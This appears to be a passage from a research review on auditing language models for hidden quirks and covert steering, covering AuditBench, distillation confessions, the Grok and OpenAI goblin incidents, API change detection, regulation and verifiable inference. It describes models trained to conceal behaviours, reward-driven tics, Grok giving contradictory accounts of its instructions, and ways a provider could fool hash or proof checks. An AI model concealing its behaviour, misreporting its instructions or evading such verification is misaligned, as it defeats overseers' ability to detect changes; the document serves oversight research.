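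A tool can make a large difference when the evidence suggests an obvious next question. For example, one quirk is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On document-trained models with SFT, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features about AI governance, and 14 with activation oracles. The Contextual Optimism quirk was harder to find, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when automated user sampling made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the quirk in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with SFT.

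Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The success rates therefore apply to this agent with these tools, and a better agent could score higher even if methods for reading activations did not improve.

### Whether the quirks were there to find

An audit can also fail because the test model doesn't have the quirk it is supposed to have. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. They decided in advance that a model had to show its quirk in more than 50% of answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only seven passed. The six that failed were meant to flatter, defer to users, promote themselves, favour Russia's interests, write reward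 functions that an AI could cheat, or hide messages in training data.

Kane and colleagues checked smaller models based on Qwen3 14B, all trained with transcripts and KTO, whereas AuditBench's main results come from models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues had tested each Llama model on 50 scenarios and found that it showed its quirk more than the original model did, though exceeding the original by any margin is a much weaker standard.

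Some of the failures may also come from how Kane and colleagues defined the quirks, because a model could have the intended quirk and still fail their test. Their test for flattery looked for unwarranted praise of weak work, while AuditBench's flattery is meant to be sensible and appropriate. The preference for Russia is meant to be subtle, but the test required a conclusion that favours Russian positions.

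The check makes AuditBench's absolute success rates less reliable, particularly for the hardest group. If 6 in 13 of the Llama models with transcript training and KTO were equally weak, and the agent never found their quirks, the average success rate of 22.2% would rise to about 41% on the others. Much of what looks like skilful concealment would then be explained by models having no quirk to conceal. This assumption is pessimistic, but it shows how much the success rates depend on the strength of the quirks. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because every tool was tested on the same models.

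Success on a weak quirk can also be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents using chat alone reliably identified flattery and self-promotion, two of the quirks that failed the check in Qwen. The Llama versions may show these quirks more clearly, but flattery is also easy to guess in ten tries. Only runs on models without the quirk could separate the two explanations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that AuditBench did not hold the strength of a quirk constant when comparing training methods. They held it constant in their own models, which have about 1 billion parameters. One group mentions submarines whenever a conversation concerns the military, another favours Italian food, and a third treats false claims about baking as true. Among models that showed a quirk about equally often, the training method still strongly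 affected how easily the quirk could be read from their activations. It was often harder to read in models that had learned it during the developer's normal preference training than in models trained on it afterwards. If larger models behave the same way, quirk strength can't explain all the differences between AuditBench's groups.

Test models can also have unintended quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts and found that many KTO models, after finishing their own message, went on to write the user's next one. A mistake in the training data caused this, so they corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should also stay about as capable as the original, because findings from a damaged model may not apply to undamaged ones. AuditBench offers limited evidence of this. Three of the retrained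 models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests, but they sometimes wandered off topic or made up facts about themselves.

### Retraining a small share of the weights

Kane and colleagues screened the models to test a detection method of their own, limited-parameter fine-tuning. They reasoned that a model which already has a habit, even one that appears only in rare situations, should need less training to show it everywhere. The method has four steps:

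1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the suspect model on them briefly, allowing only a small random share of the trainable weights to change.
3. Score how strongly the model now shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide by its score after training with all the weights.
4. Repeat this with a model believed not to have the quirk, or with examples of other behaviours.

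Suppose the suspect model scores 60 with limited training and 80 with full training, a ratio of 0.75, while the comparison model scores 8 and 80, a ratio of 0.1. The difference suggests that the suspect already had the behaviour. The limited training has to update the right share of weights, because neither model learns anything if the share is too small, and both learn the behaviour completely if it is too large.

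The first test used five 8-billion-parameter models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten direct attacks, including prefilling, could not distinguish these models from matched models without the quirk. Fine-tuning a limited number of weights distinguished the two models in all five pairs, and for most quirks the difference was greatest when 3% to 10% of the weights could change.

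It also separated the seven AuditBench models from Qwen3 14B, most clearly at 10% to 20%. The examples only had to be related to the quirk. Defend Objects, for instance, makes a model increasingly protective of the dignity of inanimate objects. Kane and colleagues trained the model on answers to an electronics recycler's staffing questions, in which the assistant added that old laptops deserve respectful handling.

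These seven models had passed a screen for strong quirks, so the result may not extend to the six that failed. The comparison model was also the original Qwen, which had none of the extra training, so part of the difference could come from that training in general. The first test avoids this problem because its comparison models had similar training without the quirk.

The method also worked on habits that nobody had deliberately implanted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. With 5% of the weights free to change, its ratio for this habit was 0.64, compared with 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, readily learned to do so with 5%. It needed at least 25% to learn to mention birds in almost every sentence, so a model without a fixation seems slow to pick one up when few weights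 can change.

This method is closer to a test than an audit, as defined at the start of this section, because someone has to supply examples of the suspected behaviour. An auditor could work through a long list of suspicions, but that would take a lot of computing. The AuditBench experiments took about 72 hours of computing on high-end processors, or roughly ten hours per quirk. The method doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not measured its false-positive rate.

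### Questioning a student

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), Prasanna, Tay and Westover suggest training a second model, the student, to imitate the model under audit, and then questioning the student. They had AuditBench models answer ordinary chat requests, then used distillation, training the original Llama 3.3 70B to match the audited model's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. If the student learns the quirk faster than the habit of hiding it, it should reveal the quirk more readily than the audited model does.

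They asked suspects and students 50 questions, such as what makes them different from other AI assistants, under three system prompts. The average confession rates for the 14 document-trained models with SFT were as follows:

| How strongly the system prompt encouraged disclosure | Suspect | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 4% | 16% |
| More | 7% | 40% |
| Most | 22% | 65% |

The comparison somewhat favours the students, because each student's figure is its highest rate at any point in training. A control shows that this can't explain most of the difference. For 12 of the 14 quirks, students of a model without a quirk falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time, even with the strongest prompt. For the other two, emotional bonding and self-promotion, the rate reached 16.5%, so a confession to either is weaker evidence.

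The confessions also helped an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that didn't know the quirk. Given only three randomly chosen answers produced under the strongest prompt, it identified at least the quirk's topic in 78% of attempts for students and 38% for suspects.

Removing every training answer that visibly showed the quirk made no significant difference to how often the student models reported it. More than 80% of the time, students of the Increasing Pep model reported becoming peppier over a conversation, although they had been trained only on single answers. Traits can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

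The gains were much smaller in two other settings. A student with 8 billion parameters confessed only 18% of the time, so the method seems to need a student that shares the suspect's base model. Students of KTO models reached only 7%, up from 0.3% for the suspects. Prasanna and colleagues think KTO may have damaged the suspects' knowledge of their own quirks, leaving the students little to confess. They left out transcript-trained models, which rarely describe their quirks even before training against confession, so there is no evidence yet that distillation helps with AuditBench's hardest group.

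### Audits of steered models

All the quirks in these audits came from training. No published audit appears to have required investigators to discover that someone was secretly steering a model while it ran. *Steering Awareness* trained models to report when they were being steered, but did not test whether outside investigators could tell. *SteerCheck* (2026) audits whether steering is reliable and specific, and does not look for hidden steering. Szablewski and colleagues built models whose quirk came from a run-time instruction, but left them out of their main results because the quirk appeared in up to 12.5% of unrelated answers.

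Some of the findings should still apply to steered models. An agent can ignore a useful tool or misread its output whether the quirk was trained in or steered. Ordinary chat works on any running system, and it was enough to find the more obvious trained-in quirks. A few questions would probably reveal the fixation in a model steered as strongly as Golden Gate Claude. Conditional steering could produce a quirk like Contextual Optimism, which the agent rarely found through chat alone.

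The success of automated text completion probably won't carry over to steered models, because it seems to have depended on documents about the quirk. Confessions probably won't work as well either, because steering doesn't teach the model any facts about its own behaviour. Limited-parameter fine-tuning would also reveal nothing if the auditor received only the weights, because steering doesn't change them. It might work if the steering code kept running during the fine-tuning, but Kane and colleagues did not try this.

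Distillation is more promising, because the student learns from the suspect model's output. In a separate experiment, Prasanna and colleagues used a system prompt to make a Qwen model express a preference for a particular animal, then removed every answer that mentioned the animal or used related words. A Llama student trained on the remaining answers still expressed that preference 34% of the time. A change made only at run time can therefore leave a trace in the model's output even when the text never mentions the preference. Nobody has shown the same for a steering vector, and an animal preference is much simpler than most AuditBench quirks.

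Researchers could test this directly by giving AuditBench's agent the same chat model with steering, with a system prompt that produces the same habit, and with neither, and letting it answer that nothing is wrong. The agent would need to audit each version once through chat alone and once with access to the activations, where a feature clamped on every token might be easier to spot than a trained-in quirk.

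## Tracing the cause of a fixation in a deployed model

AuditBench's quirks all came from training, but a user whose chatbot keeps returning to one subject sees only its answers and doesn't know the cause. The operator may have put an instruction in the system prompt, training may have left a habit in the weights, or a program may be steering the activations.

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that answers alone can't always settle the question. Let P(w) be the probability that an unmodified model gives to the next token w, and let Q(w) be the probability that the operator wants. Before the program picks a token, it can add

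log(Q(w) / P(w))

to the model's score for each one. The result is exactly Q, as long as Q doesn't require a token that the model considers impossible. Suppose a model gives "tax" a probability of 90% and "bridge" 10%. Adding 1.61 to the score for "bridge" and subtracting 0.59 from the score for "tax" makes them equally likely. Another model could have learned in training to give each word 50%, and nobody could tell the two systems apart from their text. Nor could they tell live steering from the same constant vector saved into the weights.

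The proof applies to systems that match on every prompt. In practice, changes to a deployed model also differ in when they start, which products they affect and what else they disturb. Two incidents show how much these differences can help in tracing the cause.

### Grok in May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, users had asked about a wrestling match, a baseball player's earnings, and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Grok often answered the question before raising the conspiracy theory. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, it gave a baseball player's statistics,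 then brought up attacks on farms and the song "Kill the Boer".

Grok's behaviour meets all four conditions for a fixation, including persistence, for which the accounts of Golden Gate Claude include no test. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how users told Grok that it was off topic, which is close to asking it to stop, and how it apologised and immediately returned to the subject of South Africa. xAI later blamed a prompt, so a fixation that continues after complaints isn't necessarily a sign of steering.

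Before xAI explained the behaviour, 404 Media asked two computer scientists what might have happened. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought someone had put text about South Africa in front of every user's message. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt. He said further training might instead have made the model apply a new pattern everywhere, or xAI might have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge. Riedl thought nobody would amplify a concept this way by accident.

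Guzdial's argument about speed is stronger than his argument about relevance. Bad training and steering can both produce irrelevant remarks, but they take more preparation than editing a prompt, although an operator who already has a steering vector or a second set of weights can switch to it quickly. Grok's fluency is another clue, because it still answered the baseball question, whereas Louapre's steered Llama often wrote badly or failed to mention its topic. Replies that the press quoted also named the same song and the same lobby group, AfriForum. A prompt that mentioned both would explain this, but so would training data in which they often appear together.

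xAI responded more than a day later. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes its statement, which blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who had made it, but promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code,
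- add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since someone had got around the existing process,
- set up a team to respond to problems with Grok's answers around the clock.

CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the behaviour independently, so there is little doubt about what happened or when, but outsiders could not confirm the cause. Grok gave contradictory accounts, saying that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim but telling some users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real. It also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the changed text of its prompt, though Platformer warns that chatbots can make such things up. Many of the replies were also deleted, which made it harder for outsiders to count how often the topic had appeared.

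Publishing the prompts helps, but readers can't check that the live service uses the published version, and other parts of the system may change too. In February 2025, xAI reversed a prompt change that had stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. The Decoder reports that in April Grok was still not repeating its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suggests fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities as the cause, but an ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

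A prompt edit is still the best explanation for the events of May. It is the easiest of the three changes to make, it fits the sudden start and end, and xAI had admitted to a similar edit three months earlier.

### OpenAI's goblins

The second case developed over several months, and OpenAI could investigate it using internal access. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was clearly a quirk, but OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so it may have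 been too rare to count as a fixation.

GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Mentions were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt asking for a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of answers allows a fair comparison:

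- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- all other answers: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342
- ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

On average, a Nerdy answer therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an answer in any other setting.

These figures make the Nerdy prompt a plausible cause, but they don't establish it. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI quotes don't mention creatures, and the habit had grown from one model to the next. People who choose Nerdy may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI's next analysis avoided that problem by comparing different answers to the same task.

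In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and a reward score determines which ones the training encourages. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with creatures. If creatures made no difference, the figure should be around 50%. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how large the differences were. The answers with creatures may have scored well because they were more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that mentioning creatures raised the reward.

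The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they were much rarer without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

Later training could then strengthen the tic. Developers sometimes use a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once a reward has made a tic more common, more of these examples contain it, and a model trained on them uses it more often. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

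OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions rose again in that model even though it never had a Nerdy setting. This is good evidence that the habit was in the weights and did not depend on the prompt.

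As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, so anyone can run the same tasks with and without it. If the goblins come back without it, the instruction was suppressing a habit with another cause.

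OpenAI gave much more evidence for its explanation than xAI did, and that evidence is consistent. Outsiders still can't inspect the rewards or the training data, and can only count mentions of creatures in the answers they receive.

### Counting a suspicious word

A strong fixation is easy to detect. If a topic appears in half of all answers, a tester who sends five unrelated prompts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of seeing it at least once.

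A rare tic takes far more work. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so suppose that 0.1% of answers mentioned goblins before GPT-5.1. An increase of 175% would bring this to 0.275%. The standard formula for comparing two rates, p and q, gives the number of answers needed from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.00275, the tester needs about 9,600 answers from each version and should expect roughly 10 mentions in the first set and 26 in the second. The number needed depends heavily on the assumed starting rate. At 1%, about 940 answers from each version would be enough, but at 0.01% the tester would need about 96,000.

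The tester also has to know which word to count. Checking 100 words at the 5% threshold would produce about five false positives if nothing had changed. Dividing the 5% among the 100 words fixes this, but raises the number of answers needed to about 23,000 from each version. OpenAI had a researcher's suggestion and huge numbers of past answers to search. An outsider would have to pay for new answers, and may no longer have access to the old model.

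### Testing whether the model has changed

Some tests can detect a change in a model even when no particular word is suspected. They check whether a provider's API, the interface through which other programs use a model, still serves the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this by statistically comparing two sets of answers. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test counts the positions at which characters or tokens differ between answers, so it needs only the text.

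This test is weak when the change is small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on models with quantized weights, which are rounded to save memory. For the smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which was also its false-positive rate. Differences in the software that runs a model could also cause false results.

Token probabilities are more informative than the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because servers process requests in batches of different sizes. The researchers therefore average each token's value over several requests and measure the average difference between two periods. To see how large a difference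 chance could produce, they repeatedly shuffle the measurements between the periods.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, each made by fine-tuning the model, removing weights or adding random noise. They report accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). Their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with their method, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

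The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, so the false-positive rate in real use is unknown.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model without token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. The answer to such a prompt can vary even when the program is set to pick the most likely token, and a tiny change to the model can break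 the tie. With five prompts and three answers to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The AUC was 0.87 for models with one step of fine-tuning. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes, one of which matched a model replacement that the provider had announced.

The number of false alarms depends on the threshold, so an operator can't predict it from an AUC of 0.9 alone. With hourly checks, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 88 false alarms a year for a single endpoint. In the 2025 monitoring, the researchers used a much stricter threshold, a score at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

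Neither study tested activation steering. Steering that acts on the prompt should change the probabilities of the first output token, but steering that starts after that token would not. The monitoring also has to cover the right product. xAI said that the change in May affected the prompt of its reply bot on X, so monitoring its API might not have detected it. That result would still have been useful, because if one product has a fixation and the model behind the API hasn't changed, the likely cause is the product's prompt or the code that runs it.

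### Surprise under the original weights

If a service claims to run an open model, an outsider can download the original weights and calculate how probable the service's answers are under the original model. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is its probability under that model. Sentences about a bridge in an answer about tax should contain tokens with high surprise.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues use a similar score in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). At each step, they rank every possible token from most to least likely under the original model, then average the logarithm of the rank over the tokens in the answer. For each of 100 prompts, they collect one answer from the service and 100 from the original model, and see where the service's answer scores among the 100. If the models are the same, about 10 of the service's 100 answers should fall in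 the highest-scoring tenth. If 40 do, the models almost certainly differ.

The researchers set the false-positive rate at 5% and varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test detected hidden system prompts that make models ignore their safety rules 86% to 90% of the time. It detected coarse quantization (4 bits per weight) 39% to 64% of the time, but finer quantization (8 bits) only 5% to 13%. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them. When the researchers ran the unaltered models on a different processor, the test wrongly reported a difference 6% to 9% of the time. They limited answers to 30 tokens, so the test could miss a chatbot that, like Grok, answers the question before changing the subject.

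Steering often makes text more surprising. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) steered models towards improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, and surprise under the unsteered model rose in that order. But strong steering can also make text more predictable. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured perplexity, which rises with average surprise. Perplexity exceeded 2,400 when steering made Qwen2.5 incoherent but was low when Gemma 3 repeated words such as "contentment", so a tester who looked only for high surprise would miss the repetition.

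*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) is the closest test of whether steering leaves a detectable trace in text. Pletenev wanted to use steering as a watermark. He steered two small models towards formality, sentiment or complexity, or in a random direction, then had another program paraphrase the texts. He used a classifier to try to identify the steered texts from the activations they produced in the unsteered model. At the lowest strength, when the text was still fluent, the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.65. At four times that strength, the AUC for the random direction reached 0.86 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen, higher than for most of the meaningful directions. The classifier was therefore mainly detecting distortion rather than a particular concept.

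An auditor might do better with the original answers than Pletenev did with paraphrases, and a fixation on one topic is easier to notice than a slightly formal style. But Pletenev trained the classifier on labelled examples of steered text, which an outsider would not have. In Qwen, some steering also made the text more generic and reduced its perplexity by 10% to 28%. Zhu and colleagues' test is useful in such cases because it checks for unusually predictable answers as well as unusually surprising ones.

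None of these studies compares the same habit produced by steering, by an instruction and by training, so they give no error rates for telling the three causes apart.

### Separating the causes

An auditor who can get enough token probabilities can learn something about which part of a model changed. A model's last step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which is the same for every prompt, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so only some combinations of scores are possible, and the matrix determines which. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) calls this set the model's image. A change in the image suggests fine-tuning that altered the matrix. If the scores change but the image stays the same, the cause could be a hidden prompt or fine-tuning that left the matrix alone.

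Like a new prompt, steering at a middle layer doesn't change the matrix, so this method can't tell the two apart. The method also needs far more probabilities than the 5 to 20 that APIs usually return. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the same access problem for a method that identifies models by a related property of their outputs.

Changing one part of the system at a time is more practical. A developer may be able to use the same model through an API without the product's system prompt, and anyone can run an open model on their own computer. Camargo also suggests repeating prompts from different accounts and places. The reported number of input tokens can also be a clue, because a hidden instruction increases it, although standard formatting adds a few tokens too.

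An operator can combine causes or switch models without notice, so none of these observations is conclusive by itself:

| Observation | Instruction | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixation starts and stops within hours | Likely | Only if the operator switches models | Likely |
| It disappears when the system prompt does | Yes | Possible if the habit depends on the prompt | No, if the steering continues |
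| It appears when someone runs the supplied weights elsewhere, without the prompt | No | Yes | Only if someone saved the vector into the weights |
| It spreads across settings and later models | Only if they share the instruction | Likely, as with the goblins | Only if the operator steers them too |
| The text becomes repetitive or incoherent | Unusual | Possible after poor training | Common at high strengths |
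| The number of input tokens rises | Yes, if the count includes hidden text | No | No |
| The probabilities of the first token change | Likely | Likely | Likely, unless steering starts later |
| The training data or rewards favour the habit | Not expected | Strong evidence | Not expected |

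## Rules and checks for changes to deployed models

Outsiders can rarely prove which part of a chatbot changed, so some rules require the company that runs it to record or disclose changes. Lawmakers mostly wrote these rules with training in mind. To see how they apply to steering, suppose a company adds a steering vector to its public chat model, leaves the weights and system prompt unchanged, and tells nobody. The vector could give the model a harmless fixation on a bridge or make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

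### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market under its own name. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

A different company that adds the vector becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is one third of the computing used to train the original model. For most models, the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. Steering doesn't update any weights, so none of its computing counts towards the threshold for these models.

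A more generous count of the compute would still fall far below the threshold. The guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Making a persona vector takes about 200 answers. At 500 tokens each, in a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 4.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The threshold for a model that took 10²³ operations to train is 3.3 × 10²², about seven million times higher.

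The underlying criterion is whether a change significantly alters a model's systemic risk, and a vector that weakens refusals might still do that. The guidelines call the compute threshold indicative, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as if it were the whole test. The FAQ also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. So the Commission would probably not treat the company as a provider, but a court could disagree.

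A company that steers its own model is already the provider. The European Commission regards any further development by the provider, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date throughout. But the examples of development in the Commission's guidelines are distillation, quantization and merging weights, all of which produce different weights. A provider could therefore argue that steering is a way of using the model rather than developing it. Even if the provider recorded a steering vector, ordinary users might never learn of it, because the documentation goes to companies that build on the model and, on request, to regulators.

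Providers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties. They must assess and reduce systemic risks continuously and report serious incidents. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties depend on the risk, not on how the provider changed the model, so they should cover a steering vector that weakens refusals of dangerous requests, but probably not one that makes the model fixate on a bridge.

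Providers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping model documentation up to date. They must also keep it as evidence and protect it from unintended alteration, according to the law firm Freshfields. This protects the documents but not the running model. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk must also submit a safety report before release and update it as risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code's safety chapter covers models but not the AI systems built around them (European Commission, 2025), so a company might claim that its steering code is part of the system rather than the model.

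The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This wording doesn't mention weights or computing power, so it could cover steering that changes a model's behaviour enough. The developer would be the first to judge whether a change was substantial, and one that wanted to hide a steering vector would presumably decide it was not.

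The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists further duties under SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and larger developers must also regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Neither duty would cover a model's fixation on a bridge.

AB 1405, which concerns the registration of AI auditors, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The bill doesn't require audits or prescribe how to carry them out, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the 2025 version. It would therefore help a customer find an auditor but wouldn't make a company disclose steering.

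Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Like SB 53, it requires transparency reports for new or substantially modified frontier models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It also requires annual independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with the act. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's procedures without looking for a steering vector.

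| Rule | Bridge fixation | Weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, steering by another company | No | Unlikely, given the compute threshold |
| AI Act, documentation by the provider | Arguable | Arguable |
| AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Very unlikely | Yes, if systemic risk rises |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | Only if the change is substantial | Plausible |
| AB 1405 | No | No |

### Controls inside the company

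A company can also adopt controls that no law requires, as xAI promised to do after the Grok incident. Outsiders can spot a changed instruction in a published system prompt, but they can't tell from it whether the model is being steered.

A change log with two-person approval could catch steering by a single employee if it covers everything that affects the model's answers. If staff need approval to edit the prompt but not the code that runs the model, someone can add αv without it. Staff can also bypass a review, as someone did at xAI, so the software should refuse to load unapproved changes. Two-person approval doesn't prevent steering that the company's management wants.

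A signed record of the whole serving configuration makes changes harder to hide. A program computes a hash for the weights, the prompt, the code, the settings and any stored vectors. A hash is a short string that in practice changes whenever any part of a file changes. The company signs the list of hashes and can publish it without revealing the prompt or the weights. If someone raises the steering strength in a settings file from 0 to 8.5, the hash of that file changes. But if the serving code accepts the strength as part of each request, the signed files stay the same, so the record has to include those values too. Even then, the record shows only what the company says it runs.

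### Proving what the service ran

Researchers have developed several ways to check that claim, mostly to stop providers from cutting costs. *FlashProve-Next* lists smaller models, coarser number formats and cached answers among the possible substitutions. Steering saves no money, and none of this research appears to have tested a steering vector. We can still predict how some of the methods should respond to one.

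*DiFR* describes a replay check. A customer asks the service always to choose the most probable token, then feeds the answer to a trusted copy of the model to see whether it would have chosen the same tokens. The provider doesn't have to cooperate, and the method already works for open models. It should detect a steered fixation, because the answer would contain tokens the unsteered model wouldn't have chosen. But weak steering might change only a few tokens, and rounding differences can do that too. The check would also miss conditional steering if none of the test questions triggered it. The customer needs the full input, including any hidden prompt.

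TOPLOC, described in *From Models to Services* (2026), checks the activations instead. The provider supplies hashes of its activations that tolerate small rounding differences, and a verifier compares them with its own run of the same text. If the provider hashed the steered activations, a strong steering vector should cause a mismatch. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can generate the text by any method and compute matching hashes afterwards. A provider could generate an answer with steering on, run the finished answer through the unsteered model, and submit hashes of the activations from the second run. To prevent this, the verifier must also check how the provider chose each token.

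Cryptographic proofs can establish that a program carried out exactly the agreed computation, so an undeclared addition would make the proof fail. *From Models to Services* reports that zkLLM, one such system, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. If each proof took 15 minutes, proving every answer from a service that gives a million a day would require more than 10,000 provers running around the clock, so random spot checks would be more practical.

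*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to make proofs practical for commercial services. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then proves that a run matched them without revealing the prompts. The proof allows a small share of the computation, measured by amount of compute, to fall outside the normal rounding error. Steering could fit within this allowance, because the program adds the vector at one point and the later layers then work correctly on the result. In a 32-layer model, the faulty part would be at most one layer's share, about 3%, and perhaps far less. Whether the proof failed would depend on the threshold and on how finely the method divides the computation. If the provider included the vector in its commitment, the proof would succeed, and customers would know only that the configuration had changed.

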